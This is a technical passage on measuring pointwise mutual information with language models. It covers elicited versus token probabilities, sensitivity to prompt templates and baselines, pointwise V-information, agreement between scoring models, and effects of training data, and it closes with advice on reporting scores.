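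To estimate p(y | x), the prompt gives the model x and a short list with y and a few other candidates, and asks for a probability for each. If the list is closed, the probabilities must add up to 1, so the model in effect reports

p(y | x) / (sum of p(y′ | x) over the listed candidates)

In a made-up example, 4% of people answer "boat" to the cue "river", and the other words on the list account for 1% between them. The closed list turns the 4% into 80%, which is 20 times too high and adds 3.0 nats to the PMI. Woodrow and Piech therefore add an option called OTHER for every response not on the list, so the model can give 4% to "boat" and 95% to OTHER.

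The OTHER option helped most where the list covered the smallest share of the possible answers. With Claude Sonnet 4, the rank correlation between the estimated and the true p(y | x) rose from 0.21 to 0.45 on word associations, where the list had only five of more than 10,000 possible responses. It rose from 0.22 to 0.27 on the 28 emotions and stayed at 0.80 on ChaosNLI, where the list already contains all three labels. A longer list can also lower the rank correlation with the true PMI. When Woodrow and Piech listed 20 emotions instead of 5, that correlation fell from 0.56 to 0.47, and the share that the model gave to OTHER fell from 34% to 11%.

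A PMI estimate also requires p(y), which the researchers elicited by asking separately how common y is in the whole dataset. The table shows the rank correlation between estimated and true PMI. The last two rows instead use true base rates, the values of p(y) counted from people's answers.

| Method | Word associations | GoEmotions | ChaosNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed list, no baseline | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
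| Closed list minus elicited baseline | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| List with OTHER minus elicited baseline (PromptNCE) | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Direct question about y minus elicited baseline | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| PromptNCE with true base rates | 0.88 | 0.65 | about 0.78 |
| True base rates alone, ignoring x | 0.86 | 0.77 | −0.03 |

The better estimates of p(y | x) hardly improve the PMI, because the baseline is the larger source of error on two of the datasets. Ranking the word pairs by the rarity of the response alone gives 0.86, which is better than every method that estimates the base rates. Log p(y) varies 3.9 times as much as log p(y | x) among these pairs, so most of the differences in PMI come from the rarity of the response. In ChaosNLI the ratio is 0.07, so the baseline barely matters.

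The wording of the baseline question has a large effect. Woodrow and Piech compared a bare question about the base rate with a longer one that includes a few examples from the dataset and, for word associations, typical ranges for common and rare words. With Claude Sonnet 4, the longer question raised the rank correlation with the true base rates from 0.63 to 0.73 on word associations and from 0.44 to 0.74 on emotions. The figures for emotions are rough because there are only 28 base rates to rank.

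Wording can even change which quantity the answer estimates. In theory, a closed list can give PMI without any baseline. If the true y is hidden among other candidates drawn at random according to p(y), the probability that candidate i is the true one is

exp( PMI(x, yᵢ) ) / (sum of exp( PMI(x, yⱼ) ) over the list)

This holds because a rare candidate is unlikely to be there by chance. But the prompt for the emotion data asks which label a rater would choose from the list, and that choice depends on p(y | x) alone. The resulting score had a rank correlation of only 0.13 with the true PMI.

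Repeating the question does not reveal errors like these. Woodrow and Piech asked GPT-5.2 directly for p(y | x) ten times for each of 50 word pairs. The rankings from different runs had an average correlation of 0.86 with each other but about 0.43 with the truth. Averaging all ten runs only raised the correlation with the truth to 0.44, because the model was consistently wrong about the same pairs.

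### Elicited and token probabilities

Woodrow and Piech also ran GEM, the peer-review score described above, which uses token probabilities. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, its estimates of p(y | x) had rank correlations with the human data of 0.43 on word associations, 0.26 on emotions and 0.55 on ChaosNLI. A smaller scoring model did worse on all three. The elicited estimates from the list with OTHER were only slightly better on the first two datasets (0.45 and 0.27) but much better on ChaosNLI (0.80), where y is a judgement about two sentences and not a likely next word. The elicited estimates came from a different and more capable model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how the probabilities were obtained.

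Token probabilities also tend to understate how predictable people find a word. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) compares them with how people complete unfinished sentences. The model gave a probability of only about 0.25 to words that three quarters of the people chose. The two measures matched reasonably well at both ends of the scale but poorly in the middle. An error of this size lowers log p(y | x), and so the PMI score, by 1.1 nats unless the baseline contains a similar error.

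The last test in *PromptNCE* has no ground truth that can be computed by counting. A teacher read four consecutive versions of code from each of 100 students in an online programming course and wrote a short summary of what the student understood. Woodrow and Piech compared each summary with a generic one that could describe any student. With the summary as x and a program by the student as y, a good score should be higher for the teacher's summary than for the generic one.

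| Method | Programs the teacher had seen | Later programs |
|---|---|---|
| List with OTHER | 88.0% | 73.5% |
| Closed list | 80.7% | 65.0% |
| GEM, 8-billion-parameter model | 27.3% | 18.4% |

The figures are the share of comparisons in which the teacher's summary scored higher, and guessing would give 50%. The token-probability score was systematically higher for the generic summary. The baseline cannot be the cause, because log p(y) cancels when both summaries are compared on the same program. The generic summary may score higher because it describes what most programs have in common, which makes many tokens of any program slightly more probable, while the details in the teacher's summary affect only a few. A small scoring model may also have been unable to use those details.

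Elicited probabilities require a list of candidates and some examples from the dataset, and they give no breakdown by token. Surface form competition can also return, because a model may count near-synonyms of y under OTHER. That is correct only if the question is about the exact word rather than the idea.

### Changing the template

The wording around x and y also moves the score. In *POSIX*, a study of eight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024) measured how much the log-probability of a fixed response changes when a prompt is replaced by another with the same intent. For N such prompts x₁, …, x_N, with a response yⱼ of Lⱼ tokens generated from each, the index is

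sensitivity = 1 / (N(N − 1)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/Lⱼ) × | log p(yⱼ | xᵢ) − log p(yⱼ | xⱼ) |

The table shows the results for the base version of Llama 3 8B, in nats per token.

| Change to the prompt | Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | Open-ended instructions (Alpaca) |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling errors | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Paraphrase | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Different template | 1.11 | 0.15 |

On multiple-choice questions, changing the template had by far the largest effect for all eight models, at 0.8 to 1.7 nats per token. On open-ended instructions, paraphrases usually mattered more. These changes are large compared with typical PMI scores. The football sentence above had a score of 0.7 nats per token, so a shift of 0.25 would be more than a third of it. Instruction tuning did not reliably reduce this sensitivity, but adding even one worked example to the prompt almost always did.

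The index probably overstates the effect on PMI, for two reasons. Each response came from one of the prompts being compared, so it tends to be most probable after that prompt. And the index covers only log p(y | x), whereas a new template changes both terms of the score:

change in score = change in log p(y | x) − change in log p(y)

If the template shifts both terms in the same direction, part of the change cancels.

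Subtracting a baseline does not always remove much of the variation caused by prompt wording. Holtzman and colleagues tried 15 templates on a test of whether a film review is positive or negative. With domain-conditional PMI, which subtracts a baseline, the largest GPT-3 model was right 74.8% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 14.0 percentage points across templates. Plain probability gave 72.5%, with a standard deviation of 15.7 points.

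Newer small models show the same sensitivity. In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) tested 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters, using 12 templates combined with 500 questions from each of several datasets. They measured how much of the variation in the next token's logit, the raw number that a model turns into a probability, was due to the template and how much to the question. The template accounted for more than the question in every model except the two smallest versions of GPT-2. This does not translate directly into PMI, because adding the same amount to every token's logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

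Liu and Chu also measured how far small edits to a prompt moved the model's internal representation of it. Misspelling one to three words moved it most, followed by formatting slips such as extra spaces or stray punctuation. Replacing the same number of words with synonyms moved it least. Typos probably have a larger effect than synonyms because they break words into unfamiliar tokens. A typo in one of two prompts is therefore a source of error in a PMI score, even if a human reader would hardly notice it.

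### Reporting the spread

A single PMI score doesn't show how much it depends on these choices, so it is better to compute the score with several templates and baselines and report how much it varies. The table does this for the ferry example, again with invented numbers. Each cell gives the score of the bread sentence, then the score of the storm sentence, in nats.

| Template | Baseline: template without x | Baseline: random statement | Baseline: average over 100 statements |
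|---|---|---|---|
| "Island news:" | 6.0 / 2.5 | 6.5 / 4.0 | 5.0 / 2.0 |
| "From the island's newspaper:" | 5.4 / 3.1 | 6.1 / 4.6 | 4.8 / 2.4 |
| "A list of facts:" | 6.8 / 7.3 | 6.6 / 5.9 | 5.3 / 4.1 |

A report could give the median and range, which are 6.0 (4.8 to 6.8) for the bread sentence and 4.0 (2.0 to 7.3) for the storm sentence. The ranges overlap, but the bread sentence scores higher in eight of the nine cells, which is more direct evidence of their ranking. The exception uses a heading that does not indicate that news follows.

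The index by Chatterjee and colleagues suggests a single figure for the spread. For the scores s₁, …, s_T from T templates with the same type of baseline, take the average difference between two of them:

spread = 2 / (T(T − 1)) × Σ | sᵢ − sⱼ |, summed over every pair of templates

With the template alone as the baseline, the spread is 0.9 nats for the bread sentence and 3.2 for the storm sentence. The storm spread is larger than two of the three scores it summarises, which is a clear reason for caution.

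Some further precautions make these figures more useful:

- Choose the templates and baselines before looking at any scores. Otherwise it is easy to keep the combination that gives the expected result.
- Publish the exact text of both prompts, and give log p(y | x) and log p(y) separately. A reader who prefers another baseline can then recompute the score.
- Do not use repeated runs as the measure of spread. Token probabilities from the same prompt are nearly identical each time, and elicited ones can agree with each other while being wrong.

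Testing every combination of prompt edits may not be necessary. Oyama and colleagues tried two edits, repeating the prompt and adding "Let's think step by step", and measured the effect on the average log p(y | x) of 552 models. The effect of making both edits had a correlation of 0.987 with the sum of their separate effects. If other edits behave the same way, someone could vary the heading, the punctuation and the position of x one at a time and add up the effects. Two edits are too few to rely on this without checking a few combinations.

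## How much does the score depend on the model that computes it?

The score of a single pair can depend heavily on the model that computes it. Averages over many pairs tend to rank things in a similar order whichever model computes them, but the size of the averages still varies. Oyama and colleagues list average scores for eight models on the same 10,000 Tulu 3 pairs, ranging from 68.5 to 112.4.

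Whether this is a problem depends on what the score is used for. If the aim is to find out what a particular model treats as related, for example whether it has learned that a flooded pitch leads to a postponed match, a much lower score from another model is a finding about the two models. But if the aim is to measure how closely two texts are related, any difference between scoring models is measurement error. Xu and colleagues had this second aim when they used Llama 3.1 to study peer reviews.

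### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints* (Yilun Xu et al., 2020) introduced usable information, or V-information. This version of mutual information measures how much information about y a limited family of models, V, can extract from x, so its value depends on the choice of V.

*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2022) illustrates the dependence on the model with encryption. Suppose that x is a film review, y is its verdict, positive or negative, and someone encrypts every review with the same cipher. Each encrypted review still determines the original, so encryption doesn't change the mutual information between review and verdict. But a model that has to predict the verdict from the encrypted text will do little better than guessing, because it can't use that information.

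The definition compares two kinds of surprisal:

H_V(Y) = lowest average surprisal of y that any model in V reaches without x

H_V(Y | X) = lowest average surprisal of y that any model in V reaches with x

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If half of the reviews are positive, H_V(Y) is 1 bit. If the best model in the family has an average loss of 0.2 bits with the plain reviews, the usable information is 0.8 bits. With the encrypted reviews it is about zero, and decrypting them raises it back to 0.8 bits. Usable information can therefore increase when someone processes x, as Bayesian mutual information can. Unlike Bayesian mutual information, it is never negative, because the best model in the family can always ignore x.

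V-information equals mutual information when V contains every possible function. For any smaller family that can learn how common each y is, V-information is at most the mutual information. A larger family can extract at least as much information as a smaller one. So when a large scoring model gives higher scores than a small one, neither is necessarily wrong, because the large model may be able to use more of what x contains.

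### Pointwise V-information

Ethayarajh and colleagues also defined a score for single pairs, pointwise V-information (PVI):

PVI(x → y) = log q₁(y | x) − log q₀(y)

This looks like the PMI score, but q₁ and q₀ are two different models. The procedure is:

1. Collect a dataset of pairs and set some aside for testing.
2. Fine-tune one copy of a model to predict y from x. This copy is q₁.
3. Fine-tune another copy on the same data with an empty string in place of every x. This copy is q₀, which can only learn how common each y is.
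4. For each test pair, subtract log q₀(y) from log q₁(y | x).

The average PVI over the test pairs estimates the V-information. An ordinary PMI score should come from a single model, but PVI uses two because each must make its own prediction as well as the model family allows.

Fine-tuning gives a better baseline than an empty prompt to a fixed model, because q₀ has learned how often y occurs in the dataset. But the method needs many pairs of the same kind, so it can't score two isolated statements. The result also depends on the dataset, not just the model. For example, the text "That was great!" with the label "positive" can have a different PVI in a dataset of restaurant reviews than in one of film reviews.

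Ethayarajh and colleagues applied PVI to SNLI, a dataset in which x is a pair of sentences and y is a label for whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The three labels are about equally common, so no PVI can be much above 1.6 bits, but it can be far below zero. With BERT, one of the lowest scores, −7.9 bits, exposed a pair wrongly labeled "entailment". The first sentence described a woman laughing, and the second said that she was not laughing.

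PVI can also show what a model relies on. When BERT was trained after the words in each SNLI example were shuffled, the average PVI of the entailment pairs fell only from 1.19 to 1.13 bits. The small drop shows that BERT can predict these labels almost entirely from which words appear, even though word order affects whether one sentence entails another.

The choice of model family changes such results. In a dataset of tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, 50 offensive words carried 0.49 of the 0.72 bits that BERT could use, or 68%. *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) ran a similar test with DistilGPT2, a small relative of GPT-2, and the offensive words carried 0.56 of 0.65 bits, or 87%. Part of the gap may come from differences in the word lists. The paper also extended PVI from labels to whole texts by averaging the log-probabilities over the tokens of y.

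### The in-context version

Fine-tuning a very large model twice is expensive. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly*, replaced the two fine-tuned models with two prompts to one fixed model. One prompt contains a few worked examples, each with its x and y, and then the new x. The other contains the same y's with every x left blank:

in-context PVI = log p(y | x₁, y₁, …, xₙ, yₙ, x) − log p(y | y₁, …, yₙ)

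This is a PMI score whose baseline prompt lists typical examples of y. Lu and colleagues used numbers as labels so that each y would be a single token.

Lu and colleagues tested eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on seven datasets. The correlation between scores from different sets of worked examples averaged 0.55, with a median of 0.71, and was below 0.3 in 23% of cases. They call the estimates stable, partly because the average scores from three sets of examples did not differ significantly. But the scores of individual pairs can change a lot even when the average is stable, and the correlations suggest that they often did.

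Scores from larger models agreed better with human judgments. Pairs on which human annotators disagree are presumably harder and should have lower scores, but for models with fewer than 7 billion parameters, the correlation between score and annotator agreement was mostly negative. For the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, it was 0.17 on SNLI and 0.22 on MultiNLI, a more varied relative of SNLI. For fine-tuned BERT, it was 0.37 on SNLI and 0.23 on MultiNLI. Lu and colleagues recommend the fine-tuned version for small models.

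### Agreement between scoring models

The PVI scores that different fine-tuned models gave to SNLI examples had correlations above 0.80. On CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, the correlations were only between 0.40 and 0.65. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the gap to CoLA having less usable information, which makes the scores noisier.

A simple model shows why. Suppose that each score is the sum of a part that all scoring models share and an independent part that differs from model to model. The correlation between two models is then

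correlation = shared variance / (shared variance + model-specific variance)

If x contains little information that the models can use, the shared part of their scores hardly varies, and the correlation falls even if the noise stays the same.

The 0.80 probably overstates how well scoring models agree in general, because the main models in the study, such as BERT and GPT-2 small, were similar in size and design. Lu and colleagues found that in-context scores agreed much better between models with similar architecture and training data than between models as different as GPT-2 and the 13-billion-parameter Alpaca.

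GEM, the peer-review score, gave very similar rankings of language models with a small and a large scoring model. Xu and colleagues ranked the language models by the reviews those models wrote, computing the score once with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and once with the 70-billion-parameter version. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.93. For the two variants that put information about the paper into both prompts, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.90.

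The same two models look much less interchangeable in Woodrow and Piech's tests, which concern single pairs. The table shows the rank correlation between each model's estimates of p(y | x) and people's answers.

| Dataset | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Llama 3.1, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Word associations | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| GoEmotions | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| ChaosNLI | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The difference on GoEmotions could be chance, but the other two differences are too large for that. The figures cover only the conditional term, not the full PMI score. They also compare each model with people, not with the other model, so the two models could still agree fairly well. On ChaosNLI, the rank correlation between them could be as high as about 0.91 given these figures.

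The results are compatible because GEM ranks systems by their average scores over 300 papers. Suppose the systems' true average scores have a standard deviation of 2 nats, and each single score also contains an error with a standard deviation of 10 nats, independent for the two scoring models. For one paper, the correlation between the two models' scores is 2² / (2² + 10²) = 0.04. Averaging over 300 papers divides the error variance by 300, which raises the correlation to 4 / (4 + 100/300) = 0.92. A scoring model that is nearly useless for a single review can therefore rank systems well, especially if the systems differ as widely as small and large language models do.

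Averaging does not remove errors that always go in the same direction. In the programming course that Woodrow and Piech studied, the 8-billion-parameter model usually scored a generic summary above the teacher's summary of a particular student. Averaging over more students would only have made that wrong ranking look more certain. Two scoring models can share such an error, particularly if they are from the same family and were trained on similar text.

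The score also depends on the model when models are asked to state probabilities in words. With the list that includes OTHER, the rank correlation with the true PMI on word associations was 0.74 for GPT-5.2 and 0.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. On emotions, it was 0.48 for GPT-5.2 and 0.57 for Claude. Woodrow and Piech describe Claude as consistently better, although GPT-5.2 was slightly ahead on word associations.

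### Training data, memorised text and tuning

Training can change both terms of the score, and the effects may cancel or add up. Take the nursery rhyme "Hickory, dickory, dock" as x and "The mouse ran up the clock" as y, with invented numbers in nats:

| Scoring model | Surprisal of y at baseline | Surprisal of y after x | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has never seen the rhyme | 24 | 21 | 3 |
| Knows the rhyme | 16 | 1 | 15 |
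| Also knows the second line on its own | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The score is higher if the model has memorised the two lines together, because x then helps it predict y. Memorising y alone limits the score by lowering y's baseline surprisal, which is the most that any x can remove. A memorised text can therefore have a high or a low score, and the score doesn't show how its parts are related in meaning.

Data from Oyama and colleagues show both terms changing in real models. They compared four models before and after further training, using pairs from two collections, Tulu 3 and Infinity-Instruct. The table gives the average changes. The change in log p(y) is the difference between the other two.

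| Model and further training | Pairs scored | Change in log p(y given x) | Change in log p(y) | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B, on Tulu 3 | Tulu 3 | +108.4 | +74.1 | +34.3 |
| | Infinity-Instruct | −34.5 | −30.7 | −3.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, on Tulu 3 | Tulu 3 | +43.3 | +37.6 | +5.7 |
| | Infinity-Instruct | −9.9 | −3.7 | −6.2 |
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 3 8B, on preferred answers | Tulu 3 | −24.0 | −26.4 | +2.4 |
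| | Infinity-Instruct | −32.1 | −24.9 | −7.2 |
| Qwen2 7B, on Infinity-Instruct | Tulu 3 | +5.1 | +6.7 | −1.6 |
| | Infinity-Instruct | +5.4 | +5.0 | +0.4 |

In all four cases the score rose on the collection that matched the training and fell on the other, though some of the changes are tiny. The pairs come from the training collections, so the models may have seen these exact texts. For SmolLM2, about two thirds of the gain in log p(y | x) on Tulu 3 also appears in the baseline, so the model had mostly learned what such responses look like, with or without the prompt.

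Both Qwen models started as base models, so their rows show the effect of instruction tuning. Tuning changed the average score by at most about 6 in either direction, from starting values between 47 and 79.

The Llama model had already been trained on Tulu 3 and was then trained on pairs of better and worse answers. After the second stage, the Tulu 3 responses were less probable given their prompts, but the score rose because their baseline probability fell even more. Such training may concentrate a model's probability on its own style of answer, which would make any fixed response less likely. The empty user turn in the baseline prompt could lower the baseline probability further, since a chat model may be likely to reply to it with a greeting.

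There are only four comparisons, and Oyama and colleagues say that PMI does not reflect the training data consistently in all their analyses. But the results are a good reason to check whether the scoring model could have seen the texts. Xu and colleagues scored reviews from 2023 that were public before Llama 3.1 was released, so the reviews may have been in its training data. Their plan to use new reviews every year would reduce this risk if the scoring model is older than the reviews.

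### Maps of models

If scores depend on the model, we can describe a model by its scores. Oyama and colleagues did this for 481 models. They represented each one by a list of its PMI scores on 10,000 pairs, called a PMI vector, and drew a map in which models with similar vectors are close together.

They first made such maps from log p(y | x) alone. For that version they derived an approximate meaning for the distance between models i and j:

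KL(i, j) ≈ 1/(2N) × Σ (aᵢ − aⱼ)², summed over the N pairs

Here aᵢ is the log-probability that model i gives to a response after its prompt, minus that model's average over all pairs. The distance therefore approximates how differently the two models respond to the same prompts. Its rank correlation with direct estimates from text that the models generated was 0.94 for 8 models and 0.83 for 24.

On a map built this way for 552 models, the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families form separate regions. The maps built from PMI scores seem to reflect training data more clearly. Models trained on Tulu 3 tend to cluster on the map made from Tulu 3 pairs and scatter on the map made from Infinity-Instruct pairs. This is a visual impression from two-dimensional maps, which distort the distances between models.

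Such a map could also help in choosing scoring models. Agreement between two models that are far apart on the map is better evidence about the texts than agreement between neighbours, so the 0.93 agreement between two sizes of Llama 3.1 is weaker evidence than the same agreement between a Llama and a Qwen model would be.

### What to report

A report should name the scoring model exactly enough for someone else to load the same one. "Tulu 3 8B" could mean the version before or after training on preferred answers, and these averaged 45.3 and 38.1 on the same Infinity-Instruct pairs. Woodrow and Piech give the dated identifier of the Claude model they used, which helps because a company can change which model a short name refers to. For a model with downloadable weights, the report should also give its size, whether it is a base or tuned version, and the number format.

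The scores should come from at least two models, preferably from different families. Raw values from different models are not comparable, so a study should report the rank correlation between the two sets of scores and the share of pairs with the same sign. For example, it might say, "Over 200 pairs, the scores from the two models had a rank correlation of 0.62, and 91% had the same sign." A study that draws conclusions about single pairs should compute the correlation over single pairs, because averages can correlate highly even when the models disagree almost completely about the pairs. If the models disagree about a pair, reporting both scores is better than reporting their average.
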